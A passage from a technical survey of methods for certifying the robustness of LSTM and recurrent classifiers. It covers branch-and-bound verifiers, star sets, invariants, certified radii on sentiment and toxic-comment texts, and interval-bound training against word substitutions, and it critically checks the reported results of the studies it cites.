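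The benefit of tuning depends on the architecture. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, on LSTMs with four frames and 32 units, tuning raised the number of certified images out of 100 from 89 to 91 with one LSTM layer, and from 65 to 95 with three stacked layers. Ryou and colleagues suggest that more layers give the search more weights to adjust. More frames also add weights, but with seven frames and one layer the number rose only from 56 to 63. At $\varepsilon = 0.013$, on a two-layer network, tuning raised the number from 39 to 89.

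DeepPrism uses the same kind of search with other divisions of the rectangle. Lin and colleagues compared them on a two-layer LSTM with four frames and 32 units. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100 at three perturbation sizes and the average time per image at the largest size.

| Division of each rectangle | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.014 | ε = 0.020 | Seconds at 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
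| Two triangles | 97 | 68 | 18 | 14.5 |
| Four triangles | 97 | 72 | 20 | 22.1 |
| Two rectangles, cut one way | 97 | 54 | 7 | 17.1 |
| Two rectangles, cut the other way | 97 | 86 | 28 | 19.5 |
| Four rectangles | 97 | 93 | 54 | 21.7 |
| Sixteen rectangles | 97 | 96 | 64 | 38.4 |

At the largest perturbation, sixteen rectangles certify 64 images, compared with 18 for two triangles, but take 2.7 times as long. Four rectangles seem to be the better compromise, since they certify 54 images, compared with 20 for four triangles, and take no longer. At the smallest perturbation, finer divisions increase the running time without certifying more images.

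A finer division helps only if it produces new planes. On the rectangle worked through earlier, it cannot do so for the lower planes, because the best one is always the gentle plane, the steep plane or a mixture of the two, wherever the sample points lie. It does produce new upper planes, because these touch the curved surface at points inside the rectangle that move with the sample.

### Splitting the problem into cases

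Branch and bound makes the rectangles smaller by cutting the range of one neuron in two and proving the statement separately for each half. In the earlier example, a gate between 0.4 and 0.6 is multiplied by a second factor between −1 and 1, and the best planes are 0.2 apart at the centre. If the verifier cuts the second factor's range at zero, the planes can be 0.1 apart at the centre of each half. The original statement holds if both proofs succeed. If the proof fails for one half, the verifier can cut that half again.

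Most branch-and-bound methods were built for rectified linear units, where splitting the input range at zero leaves an exactly linear function on each side. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch-and-bound to other functions, including the multiplications in LSTMs. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international neural network verification competition in 2023 and 2024.

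GenBaB has to choose where to cut the range of a sigmoid, tanh or product, since zero is not the obvious place as it is for ReLU. Before verification, it considers many possible ranges, finds the cut for each that leaves the least total space between the bounds, and stores these cuts in a table. Building the table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, but this is needed only once per network. A cell-state unit feeds both a tanh and the next word's forget-gate product, so its cut has to account for both.

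GenBaB also has to decide which neuron to cut. Computing the true bound after every possible cut would be too slow, so GenBaB estimates how much each cut would help. For this it reuses the linear bounds on each neuron, in terms of the input, from the first verification attempt. It then makes the most promising cut and repeats until every case is proved or 300 seconds have passed.

Branching adds surprisingly little on LSTMs. Shi and colleagues tested the seven-frame network from the Prover experiments at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They also trained two LSTMs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and verified them at $\varepsilon = 1/255$.

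| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| Photographs, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| Photographs, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

Out of 100 images, branching certifies two to five more for each LSTM, whereas on a small image transformer it raised the number from 1 to 49. One possible reason is that after cutting a neuron's range, GenBaB updates that range but keeps the stored ranges of the other neurons to save time. A cut at an early word therefore doesn't narrow the rectangles at later words, where much of the slack in an LSTM builds up.

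On the digits, the larger gain came before any branching. At that stage α,β-CROWN certifies 82 images and Prover certifies 63, although Prover bounds each product in one step and α,β-CROWN relaxes the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication separately. Separate relaxation made the coarse version of Cert-RNN much weaker than the full one, but α,β-CROWN tunes its relaxations for each proof, which can evidently make up for the extra stages of approximation. For a multiplication, for instance, formulas give two lower planes that are equally close on average, and the verifier searches for the best mixture of the two.

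The lower counts for the wider photograph network aren't a fair test of whether width makes LSTMs harder to certify, because Shi and colleagues first removed the images that a basic linear verifier could already certify. If the wider network had more of these easy images, its overall certified accuracy could be higher even though fewer of its remaining images were certified.

Lin and Hong recompute the ranges at every word after a cut. Their method starts from POPQORN's bounds. To choose which neurons to cut, it scores each hidden neuron at each time step by its influence on the predicted class, using gradients at randomly perturbed inputs. It then cuts the five highest-scoring neurons whose ranges include zero, in order of time. It allows at most 31 cuts, exactly enough to cut all five neurons in every branch.

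With such a fixed budget, the method helps less on longer sequences. On plain networks with 64 tanh units, refinement completed 30 of 50 failed proofs at eight time steps but only 4 of 50 at 32. Lin and Hong also tested small LSTMs on handwritten digits, choosing the cuts for the sigmoid and tanh much as GenBaB does. Across four network widths, refinement completed 112 of 176 failed proofs at two frames and 42 of 200 at seven.

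When refinement succeeds where the basic verifier fails, it may enlarge the certified radius only slightly. Lin and Hong raised $\varepsilon$ in steps of 0.001 until the basic verifier failed, then applied refinement at that value. Success therefore shows that the radius is at least one step larger, but the number of successes does not measure how much larger it could be. A 23-word film review is also more than three times as long as their longest LSTM sequence.

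### Exact solvers, invariants and star sets

Several other approaches avoid carrying loose planes through the sentence, but they work mainly for plain recurrent networks with rectified linear units.

Exact solvers unroll the network and describe each unit without approximation. A rectified linear unit with input $v$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $r$ satisfies

$$
r \ge 0, \quad r \ge v, \quad r \le u\,\delta, \quad r \le v - l\,(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.
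$$

These conditions force $r = v$ if $\delta = 1$ and $r = 0$ if $\delta = 0$. The solver searches over the combinations of zeros and ones for all the $\delta$ variables. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with every unit whose input could be either positive or negative, so 32 units at each of 23 words could require $2^{736}$ combinations. Ryou and colleagues point out that an earlier verifier of this type does not handle LSTMs, whose activations are not piecewise linear.

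Letting $\delta$ take any value from 0 to 1 removes the doubling, but the solution is then only a bound. The allowed values of $v$ and $r$ fill a triangle around the unit's bent line. For recurrent networks with rectified linear units, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) provides both an exact set of reachable states, whose description grows with the number of undecided units, and a simpler enclosure built from triangles.

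Unrolling can be avoided by using an invariant, which is a statement about the network's memory that holds at the start and remains true after every input. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) illustrates this with a single unit that adds each new input to its stored value and replaces a negative result with zero. Every input lies between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

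They propose that the stored value is at most $3(t-1)$ before step $t$. This holds at step 1, when the memory is zero. If it holds at step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the proposed bound for step $t + 1$. The output after five steps is therefore at most 15. A solver can check both the initial case and the step from $t$ to $t + 1$ on a network of the original size with one extra input for time, however many steps there are. On speaker-recognition networks, this was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

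The difficulty is finding an invariant strong enough to prove the claim. Jacoby and colleagues search among candidate invariants of a fixed form, strengthening or weakening them when a proof fails. They leave LSTMs for future work. Every entry of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, but this invariant is far too weak to certify a prediction. Text is also difficult because the simplest form of the method assumes the same limits on the input at every step, whereas each word of a sentence has its own region around its embedding. A single region covering all of them would be enormous. Jacoby and colleagues can relax this assumption, but the invariant then has to depend on the particular words in the sentence.

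Star sets are a more flexible relative of zonotopes. A star consists of all the points

$$
c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \quad \text{with } C\alpha \le d ,
$$

where $c$ is the centre, the $v_i$ are fixed directions, and the matrix $C$ and vector $d$ impose linear constraints on the multipliers $\alpha$. These constraints can link the multipliers, which vary independently in a zonotope, so stars can also describe sets with slanted cuts. As *NNV* (2020) explains, applying a linear layer to a star or cutting it with a plane is easy. For a rectified linear unit, an exact method cuts the star at zero and follows both pieces, and an approximate one encloses the result in a single star.

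Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, extended stars from plain recurrent networks to LSTMs, which requires multiplying two stars element by element. Their published rule multiplies the centres and keeps the directions of both stars unchanged. The resulting star can omit reachable values, so it cannot support a sound proof. For example, let $p = 1 + 0.1\alpha$ and $q = 2 + 0.1\beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between −1 and 1. The true product ranges from 1.71 to 2.31, but a star with centre 2 and the two original directions covers only 1.8 to 2.2. The rule does not multiply each direction by the other star's centre, and it leaves out the term in $\alpha\beta$.

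The results also look wrong for a method described as exact. On recordings of Japanese vowels, with perturbations of 50%, the verifier certified 68.21% of sequences when one feature could change at every time step and 74.86% when all 12 features could. Allowing more features to change enlarges the perturbation region, so an exact verifier could not certify more sequences in the second case.

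## What verifiers have certified on sentiment, toxicity and question classifiers

Only a handful of studies have certified norm balls around the words of real texts, and they used short texts, small samples or both.

### Film reviews and toxic comments, one word at a time

Du and colleagues ran the largest of these tests with Cert-RNN. The classifiers labeled short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative, and online comments as toxic or normal. For each task, they trained an LSTM with 32 hidden units and a plain recurrent network of the same size. The classifiers took 100-dimensional GloVe vectors as input, with small random vectors for words not in GloVe.

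They then certified 1,000 correctly classified texts per task. As with the image frames, they perturbed one word's embedding at a time, within a cube around its original value. A text's certified radius is the smallest radius certified for any of its words.

| Texts | Network | Accuracy | Mean radius | Standard deviation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Plain recurrent | 76% | 0.0207 | 0.0098 | 40.2 |
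| Film reviews | LSTM | 82% | 0.0080 | 0.0026 | 2,464.2 |
| Toxic comments | Plain recurrent | 90% | 0.0332 | 0.0243 | 98.4 |
| Toxic comments | LSTM | 93% | 0.0117 | 0.0068 | 3,903.6 |

The times are presumably totals for all 1,000 texts, though the paper doesn't specify this, because at 41 hours per review the film-review LSTM alone would have taken 4.7 years. A total of 41 hours is about two and a half minutes per review. The binary search makes 12 proof attempts for each word, so a 22-word review needs 264 attempts, each taking roughly half a second.

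POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify a single word for these LSTMs, so Du and colleagues report no POPQORN results for them. On the plain network for film reviews, POPQORN took 22 hours and Cert-RNN took 40 minutes.

The published search adjusts $\varepsilon$ once more after its last proof attempt and reports the adjusted value, which can be about 0.0001 larger than any radius it proved. Strictly speaking, some of the reported radii are therefore not certified, though the difference is negligible next to a mean of 0.0080.

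### Why the LSTMs' smaller radii may mislead

The plain network's mean radius is 2.6 times the LSTM's on film reviews and 2.8 times on toxic comments. Du and colleagues also classified web addresses, read character by character, as malicious or harmless, and the ratio there was 3.7. The sequences averaged 22 words, 34 words and 48 characters respectively, so the ratio rises with sequence length. This fits their suspicion that errors from bounding the gate products build up from step to step, but three tasks with different data and networks are weak evidence for a trend.

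On film reviews, POPQORN certifies a mean radius of 0.0091 for the plain network, while Cert-RNN certifies 0.0207 for the same network. A looser verifier can therefore shrink the certified radius by a factor of 2.3, which is almost the whole difference between the two architectures. If Cert-RNN underestimates the LSTM's radius by about that much, the LSTM and the plain network could be equally robust.

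An attack could help show whether the LSTM is less robust than the plain network. If a perturbation smaller than the plain network's certified radius for a review changed the LSTM's prediction for the same review, the LSTM would be less robust on that review, however loose the verifier. Du and colleagues report no such attack on the text classifiers.

### Radii of defended classifiers

Du and colleagues also used certified radii to compare methods for training robust classifiers. For text, they tested only plain recurrent networks, on 500 examples per task, so the results are not direct evidence about LSTMs.

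Two of the defences were forms of adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to increase its error. A third used interval bounds to limit the worst error over a box around each training example. On toxic comments, the radius was 0.0205 without a defence, 0.0258 and 0.0238 after adversarial training, and 0.0416 after interval training. Du and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves provable robustness only slightly, while interval training improves it a lot.

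However, the same paper elsewhere reports a radius of 0.0332 for the undefended network. Relative to that value, adversarial training reduced the certified radius, and interval training increased it by 25% instead of doubling it. One of the two values for the undefended network may be a median and the other a mean, since the plot of these results marks medians.

On film reviews, interval training raised the mean radius only from 0.0207 to 0.0219, and training with Cert-RNN's tighter bounds raised it to 0.0224. Both gains are much smaller than the variation in radius between individual reviews.

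### Certified radii and tree search on the same texts

The Cert-RNN results don't include an upper bound on the true radius, but La Malfa and colleagues computed one for their own classifiers. They call the true radius the maximal safe radius, which is the distance from a text to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. POPQORN gives a lower bound on it for LSTMs with 256 hidden units, and CNN-Cert, a similar verifier, does so for convolutional networks, which read a text through small sliding windows.

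The upper bound comes from a Monte Carlo tree search for word substitutions that change the predicted class. The top level of the tree replaces one word, and each further level replaces one more. The search concentrates on the branches where the classifier's confidence drops most. A filter removes replacements of the wrong grammatical type.

With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the search broke the following percentages of about 100 texts per collection:

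| Texts | Longest text used | One word replaced | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news items (NEWS) | 14 words | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 25 words | 81.1% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| News items (AG News) | 49 words | 22.4% | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100 words | 39.7% | 43.8% | 57.5% |

The small drop in the first row is possible because the figures for several words are estimates from random replacements. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the resilience of longer texts to decisions that rest on many words. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the AG News texts were more resilient than the IMDB reviews despite being shorter.

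The filter checks grammar but not meaning, so some of these changes of class may be correct. Others are clearly errors. One classifier correctly labelled "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" as negative, but switched to positive when "gratifying" replaced "horrible" and "decently" replaced "horribly", even though the new sentence is still negative.

These results provide less evidence about LSTMs than the paper's scope suggests. Wherever the captions name the verifier, the sentiment certificates come from CNN-Cert, so they apply to convolutional networks. The results attributed to POPQORN are for news-topic classifiers.

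La Malfa and colleagues compare LSTMs with convolutional networks on news texts. For LSTMs, the certified radius is smallest for the first words of a text and tends to grow towards the end, while convolutional networks show no such trend. They conclude that recurrent models are less robust to changes in the opening words, because an LSTM passes the first word's influence through every later step.

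As in the image experiments, though, looseness in the verifier's bounds could produce the same pattern. In LSTMs that damp small disturbances, like those of Xie and Alanwar, we would expect early words to have larger true radii than later words. The success rate of tree search at each position would be evidence that doesn't depend on the verifier, but the paper reports success rates only for whole texts and for the average word.

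### The choice of embedding

La Malfa and colleagues found much larger certified radii with low-dimensional embeddings than with high-dimensional ones. For convolutional networks on the SST sentences, the average radius was 27.8% of the embedding's diameter with five dimensions and 0.2% with 100. Part of that drop occurs because the diameter grows from 2.24 to 10. The radius itself falls from 0.623 to 0.023, a factor of 27, while the percentage falls by a factor of about 140.

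An inaccurate classifier can also have a large radius. On AG News, which has four topics, an embedding trained together with the classifier gave a radius of 0.072 with five dimensions and 0.011 with 100. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 77.9% over the same range, so the classifier with the largest radius was wrong on most of its inputs. Fifty-dimensional GloVe vectors gave a higher accuracy than either, 89.2%, with a radius of 0.040.

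Whether GloVe or an embedding trained for the task gives larger radii depends on the dataset. With 50 dimensions, the trained embedding gave a radius three times GloVe's on IMDB but about half GloVe's on SST. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that a task-specific embedding helps when it has enough data to group words by the class they indicate.

The results on short news items, where the certificates appear to be for LSTMs, don't follow the trend with dimension. Going from 50 to 100 GloVe dimensions raised the radius from 0.013 to 0.018 and accuracy from 62.5% to 70%, but the radius stayed at 0.18% of the diameter.

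### Several words at once

La Malfa and colleagues certified AG News texts against simultaneous perturbations of up to five words, with each word's embedding varying within its own cube. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, the average radius was 0.040 for one word, 0.020 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five.

Each radius multiplied by the number of perturbed words is roughly 0.04, as the linear bound from back-substitution predicts when the words have similar coefficients. If this pattern held with every word of a 40-word text perturbed, the certified radius for each word would be only about 0.001. The table doesn't list the type of network that produced these radii.

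Du and colleagues tested perturbations of all inputs only on images. POPQORN can handle such perturbations, although Du and colleagues state that it cannot. Ko and colleagues derived its bound for perturbations of every input and used it in their main image experiments.

RNN-Guard, a verifier and training method from 2023, targets attacks on many inputs at once. Lin and colleagues describe its sets as twice as precise as zonotopes and include it as a baseline on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They report that it certifies 51, 39, 27, 11 and 0 of 100 reviews as the perturbation grows, but they give exactly the same five numbers for a collection of spoken digits. Two of its running times on the reviews also match those on another speech collection to the hundredth of a second. Someone probably copied results between tables, so these numbers aren't evidence of how RNN-Guard performs on text.

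That leaves Prover as the baseline for DeepPrism. Lin and colleagues used GloVe vectors and cubes, but did not report the size of this LSTM or how many words could change. The table shows how many reviews out of 100 each method certified. The methods in the first two result columns use one upper and one lower plane per gate product, and the others tune a mixture of planes from different divisions of the rectangle.

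| ε | Prover, one plane | DeepPrism, one plane | DeepPrism, two triangles | DeepPrism, four rectangles | DeepPrism, sixteen rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77 | 84 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.07 | 48 | 59 | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| 0.09 | 27 | 28 | 39 | 61 | 69 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 39 | 54 |
| 0.13 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 19 | 28 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With one plane on each side, DeepPrism certifies more reviews than Prover at all six sizes. The lead is at most 11 reviews, and at three sizes it is only one or two, which means little in a sample of 100.

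Tuning a mixture of planes has a much larger effect. At a perturbation size of 0.09, DeepPrism certifies 28 reviews with one plane and 69 with sixteen rectangles. But it also takes longer: at 0.05, the average time per review rises from 23 to 223 seconds.

At the two largest sizes, the mixture from two triangles certifies fewer reviews than the single plane. This should never happen with a perfect search, because the mixture could put all its weight on the single plane. The gradient descent that sets the weights evidently missed better ones.

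### Do small radii pick out the words that matter?

Three of the research groups also use per-word radii to judge which words a classifier relies on. They argue that a word must be important if a tiny change to its vector might alter the classifier's answer.

Ko and colleagues computed certified radii for LSTMs that classify questions by the type of answer they ask for. For two example questions, they give the radius of a certified Euclidean ball for each word and underline the three words with the smallest radii. These include "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. They say this agrees with human judgement, and they give more examples in an appendix.

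Two examples are very weak evidence. If a question has ten words and we underline three at random, each word has a 30% chance of being underlined. The chance of underlining the expected word in both questions is 9%, and it rises if more than one word in each would count as a success.

Du and colleagues give fuller evidence, printing every word's radius for five toxic comments that their LSTM classified correctly.

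| Comment begins | Word with the smallest radius | Its radius | Radii of the words before and after | Radius of the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "this is a" | stupid | 0.0178 | 0.0222, 0.0183 | 0.0564 |
| "you are an" | idiot | 0.0149 | 0.0188, 0.0188 | 0.0217 |
| "hi," | idiot | 0.0071 | 0.0110, 0.0085 | 0.0291 |
| "oh yeah," | hypocrisy | 0.0085 | 0.0129, 0.0120 | 0.0242 |
| "you must be" | loser (tied with "mental") | 0.0081 | 0.0105, 0.0134 | 0.0237 |

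In all five comments, the word with the smallest radius is an insult or an accusation. The words on either side have larger radii despite being at almost the same position in the sentence, so the radii partly reflect the words themselves.

The radius also tends to rise from the start of a comment to the end, with a rank correlation between position and radius of about 0.6 to 0.96 across the five comments. In the first comment, "junk" comes twelfth of 17 words and has a radius of 0.0334, while the harmless opening word "this" has 0.0183. Taken at face value, these radii would mean that "this" matters more than "junk". In the third comment, the two smallest radii after "idiot" belong to commas.

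Du and colleagues picked these five examples as representative of the toxic comments. They left out the normal comments because they found no significant words in them. They couldn't score the ranking over the whole test set because they had no labels for which words are important.

La Malfa and colleagues compared radii with LIME, a popular tool that explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. For an LSTM that assigned a news item to the health topic, the radii marked a colon as sensitive and LIME did not. The researchers count this in favour of radii, since a certificate accounts for curvature that a linear model ignores. But they report no substitution for the colon that changes the predicted topic. Their successful test of the word "many", described earlier, was on a convolutional network.

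There is also a cheaper way to get much the same ranking. When the perturbation is small and the bounds are tight, the radius for word $t$ is close to

$$
\varepsilon_t \approx \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_{x_t}(z_y - z_k)\|_q},
$$

the score gap divided by the size of its gradient with respect to that word's embedding. The score gap is the same for every word in the sentence, so the smallest radius belongs to the word with the largest gradient. One backward pass through the network gives all these gradients, whereas Cert-RNN needs hundreds of proof attempts per text. What the certificate adds is a guarantee, and ranking words doesn't require one. It also adds the verifier's slack, which probably favours late words.

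A small radius is therefore a reasonable hint when comparing neighbouring words, but a poor one when the words are far apart in the sentence.

### Why the radii do not compare across studies

The table collects the LSTM results.

| Study and verifier | Texts | Network and embedding | Region | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues, POPQORN | Questions | LSTM | One word, round ball | 2 printed examples | "name" and "mountain" among the three smallest radii |
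| Du and colleagues, Cert-RNN | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | LSTM, 32 units, 100-dimensional GloVe | One word, cube | 1,000 | Mean radius 0.0080 |
| Du and colleagues, Cert-RNN | Toxic comments | LSTM, 32 units, 100-dimensional GloVe | One word, cube | 1,000 | Mean radius 0.0117 |
| La Malfa and colleagues, POPQORN | Short news items | LSTM, 256 units, 100-dimensional GloVe, rescaled | One word, round ball | 100 | Mean radius 0.018 |
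| Lin and colleagues, Prover | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | LSTM of unstated size, GloVe | Cube, number of words unstated | 100 | 77 certified at 0.05 |
| Lin and colleagues, DeepPrism, one plane | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | LSTM of unstated size, GloVe | Cube, number of words unstated | 100 | 84 certified at 0.05 |

Ranking these numbers would be misleading because the shape of the region alone can change a radius tenfold. In Ko and colleagues' image experiments, the same LSTM with four frames and 32 units had an average radius of 0.0202 for cubes and 0.2321 for round balls. A cube extends much further at its corners than along its axes, so a verifier can certify only a small cube.

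Studies also calculate average radii differently. Du and colleagues take the smallest radius in each text, while La Malfa and colleagues average over the words. In the toxic comment that begins "this is a", the smallest radius is 0.0178 and the average is 0.0322.

The scale of the embedding matters just as much. If every word vector is multiplied by ten and the weights applied to it are divided by ten, the classifier gives the same answers, but every radius is ten times larger. Embeddings do differ in scale in practice. Before La Malfa and colleagues rescaled them to a diameter of 7.07, 50-dimensional GloVe had a diameter of 10.9 and one of their own embeddings had a diameter of 0.66.

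Results can differ widely even between two studies that use the same dataset, embedding method and region shape. On Rotten Tomatoes, Prover certifies 77 of 100 reviews at a radius of 0.05, more than six times Cert-RNN's mean radius of 0.0080. Given the mean and standard deviation reported for Cert-RNN, at most 0.4% of its reviews could have had a radius that large.

Better bounding planes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When the same two groups tested the same verifiers on images, the certified perturbations were broadly similar in size. The two film-review LSTMs probably differ in training or in the scale of their embeddings, and either difference could produce a gap this wide even if the classifiers handle real changes of wording equally well.

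## Training LSTMs to be certifiable against word substitutions

Jia and colleagues raised an LSTM's certified accuracy on film reviews from 0.0% to 63.0% by changing how they trained it. They used interval bounds as the verifier for both training methods. In the new method, they computed these bounds for every training review and adjusted the weights to improve both the bounds and the predictions.

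### Intervals through the cell

The computation starts from the substitution box of each word. The inputs to the gates are weighted sums, so their limits follow from the centres and half-widths of the quantities that enter them, and the sigmoid and tanh need only the two ends of their input ranges. Interval methods for image classifiers already had these rules, and Jia and colleagues added one for gate products. If $p$ lies between $l_p$ and $u_p$, and $q$ between $l_q$ and $u_q$, the smallest and largest values of $pq$ are among the four corner values

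$$
l_p l_q, \quad l_p u_q, \quad u_p l_q, \quad u_p u_q .
$$

This takes four multiplications and needs no bounding planes, so it is cheap enough to repeat at every training step. Here is the rule applied to one unit of an LSTM, with invented ranges:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old cell state | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Forget gate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Part of the old state that survives | 0.40 | 0.90 |
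| Input gate | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Candidate | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| New material | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| New cell state | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Output gate | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New hidden state | 0.10 | 0.47 |

A single word has increased the width of the cell state's range from 0.5 to 0.8. Different weights could slow this growth. If they kept the input gate between 0 and 0.02 for this word, the amount added to the cell state would lie within 0.01 of zero, and the range would be only 0.52 wide. Training for certifiability searches for weights that limit this growth and still classify the reviews correctly.

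### The loss and the widening box

Ordinary training minimises a loss $L$, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high score. From the interval bounds on the score, Jia and colleagues also compute $L_{\text{worst}}$, an upper limit on the loss for any allowed combination of substitutes. They minimise the mixture

$$
(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{worst}} ,
$$

where $\kappa$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

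Suppose a positive review has a score of 2, and the interval bounds allow anything from −1 to 5. The standard loss for two classes is $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, so the ordinary loss is 0.13 and the worst-case loss is 1.31. With a weight of $\kappa = 0.8$ on the worst-case loss, the mixture is 1.08. If the model's weights change so that the range shrinks to between 1 and 3, the mixture falls to 0.28. The score of the original review is still 2, so the ordinary loss stays at 0.13, and training on that loss alone would not favor the change.

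At the start of training, full-sized boxes can produce very wide score ranges. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with each box shrunk to the original word and widen it gradually. With $x$ the original coordinate and $\ell$ and $u$ the limits of the full box, the limits during training are

$$
x - \rho\,(x - \ell) \quad \text{and} \quad x + \rho\,(u - x) .
$$

For the LSTM, $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 passes through the training data, while $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 0.8. Training then continues at these final values until certified accuracy on a development set stops improving.

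They tested this schedule by holding one or both quantities at their final values from the start. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews.

| Schedule | LSTM | Convolutional network | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and weight both grow | 62.5% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Full box from the start, weight grows | 43.7% | 67.6% | 46.6% |
| Full weight from the start, box grows | 63.0% | 74.5% | 69.8% |
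| Both at full value from the start | 62.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that widening the box slowly is important. The last row complicates this for the LSTM, because the score is only half a point lower when the box and the weight both start at full value. Training does badly when the box starts at full size and the weight starts near zero. The first epochs are then probably ordinary training, which produces parameters with very loose bounds, and later epochs have to undo this.

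The layer that reshapes the word vectors matters more for the convolutional network. It applies a trainable linear map and a rectified linear unit to each 300-dimensional GloVe vector, and the box encloses the results. When Jia and colleagues omitted this layer, or drew the boxes around the raw GloVe vectors before applying it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% on the development set. The order matters because a linear map can turn the words of a substitution set to line up with the axes, as in the earlier example of five words in the plane. If the box is drawn first, its empty corners pass through the map along with the words.

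They also deleted every word without a counter-fitted vector, since such words have no substitutes. Otherwise, a network could raise its certified accuracy by relying on words the attacker can't replace.

### Results on film reviews

The LSTM in these experiments was bidirectional, meaning that one LSTM reads the review forwards and another backwards, and the classifier averages their hidden states. For comparison, the bag of words averages the word vectors and ignores their order. These are the results on the 1,000 test reviews:

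| Model | Standard training, certified | Standard training, under attack | Robust training, certified | Robust training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.8% | 9.6% | 68.9% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional network | 0.1% | 7.9% | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| LSTM | 0.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% | 64.7% |

Robust training greatly improves all three models, but the LSTM performs worst. It ranks below a model that ignores word order and therefore cannot distinguish "not good, just bad" from "not bad, just good".

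The training also lowers accuracy on unaltered reviews, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network. Jia and colleagues don't report this figure for the LSTM, but Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, trained a bidirectional LSTM by the same method and measured 76.8%. The loss is not due to overfitting, since the robust convolutional network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, compared with the standard network's 89% on new reviews. Making the robust network deeper or wider didn't help.

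Each pass through the data takes two to four times as long in certifiable training as in standard training. Certification is fast once the model is trained. For the convolutional network, computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Jia and colleagues also found that the attack on the robust convolutional network either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed altogether, so the training had almost eliminated errors that need many simultaneous changes. The remaining errors were mostly on reviews where the network had been unsure before any words were changed. It had been more than 70% confident on only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the standard network.

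### A test of memory

A network could make its interval bounds tight by forgetting everything quickly, which would defeat the purpose of using an LSTM. To check whether interval training allows long-term memory, Jia and colleagues invented a task with sequences of three to ten words. The LSTM must decide whether the first and last words are the same, while the attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The network therefore has to keep the first word in its state while processing very wide intervals.

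An LSTM with 300 hidden units reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. In principle, it can do this by keeping some units' forget gates near 1 and their input gates near 0 after the first word, so that the boxes for later words have little effect on those units. Other units can store the latest word and discard it at the next step.

The network got stuck unless it first had 50 passes of ordinary training, then 50 in which the box and the weight given to the worst case grew. The inputs also had only ten words, far fewer than a film review with hundreds. The attacker could never change the two words that determined the answer, whereas in a review it can also replace the words that carry the sentiment.

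### Edits written as small programs

Boxes around words cannot cover an inserted or deleted word, and they let every word change at once even if we only care about a few edits. Zhang and colleagues' ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification) addresses both limitations.

ARC takes its description of the edits from earlier work by the same three researchers, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). Each transformation is a small program with a match function, which picks out the text to edit, and a replace function, which lists what may replace it. For example, one program matches "the" or "to" and replaces it with nothing, and another matches "movie" and replaces it with "film" or "movies". A program can also insert a word by matching any word and replacing it with the same word followed by another. The user sets how many times each transformation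 may apply.

With at most one deletion and one substitution, the phrase "to the movie" has nine variants, because the deletion can remove "to", "the" or neither, and the last word has three forms. Many variants begin the same way, so ARC computes the LSTM's state for a shared beginning only once. It also merges states into boxes, keeping one box after each word of the original text for each number of edits used so far.

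Let $H_j^{a,b}$ be the box of states after the first $j$ original words, with exactly $a$ deletions and $b$ substitutions. It is the smallest box that contains up to three others:

- $\text{LSTM}(x_j,\, H_{j-1}^{a,b})$, if word $j$ stays as it is;
- $H_{j-1}^{a-1,b}$, if word $j$ can be deleted, since the LSTM never reads it;
- $\text{LSTM}(B_j,\, H_{j-1}^{a,b-1})$, if word $j$ has synonyms, where $B_j$ is the box around them.

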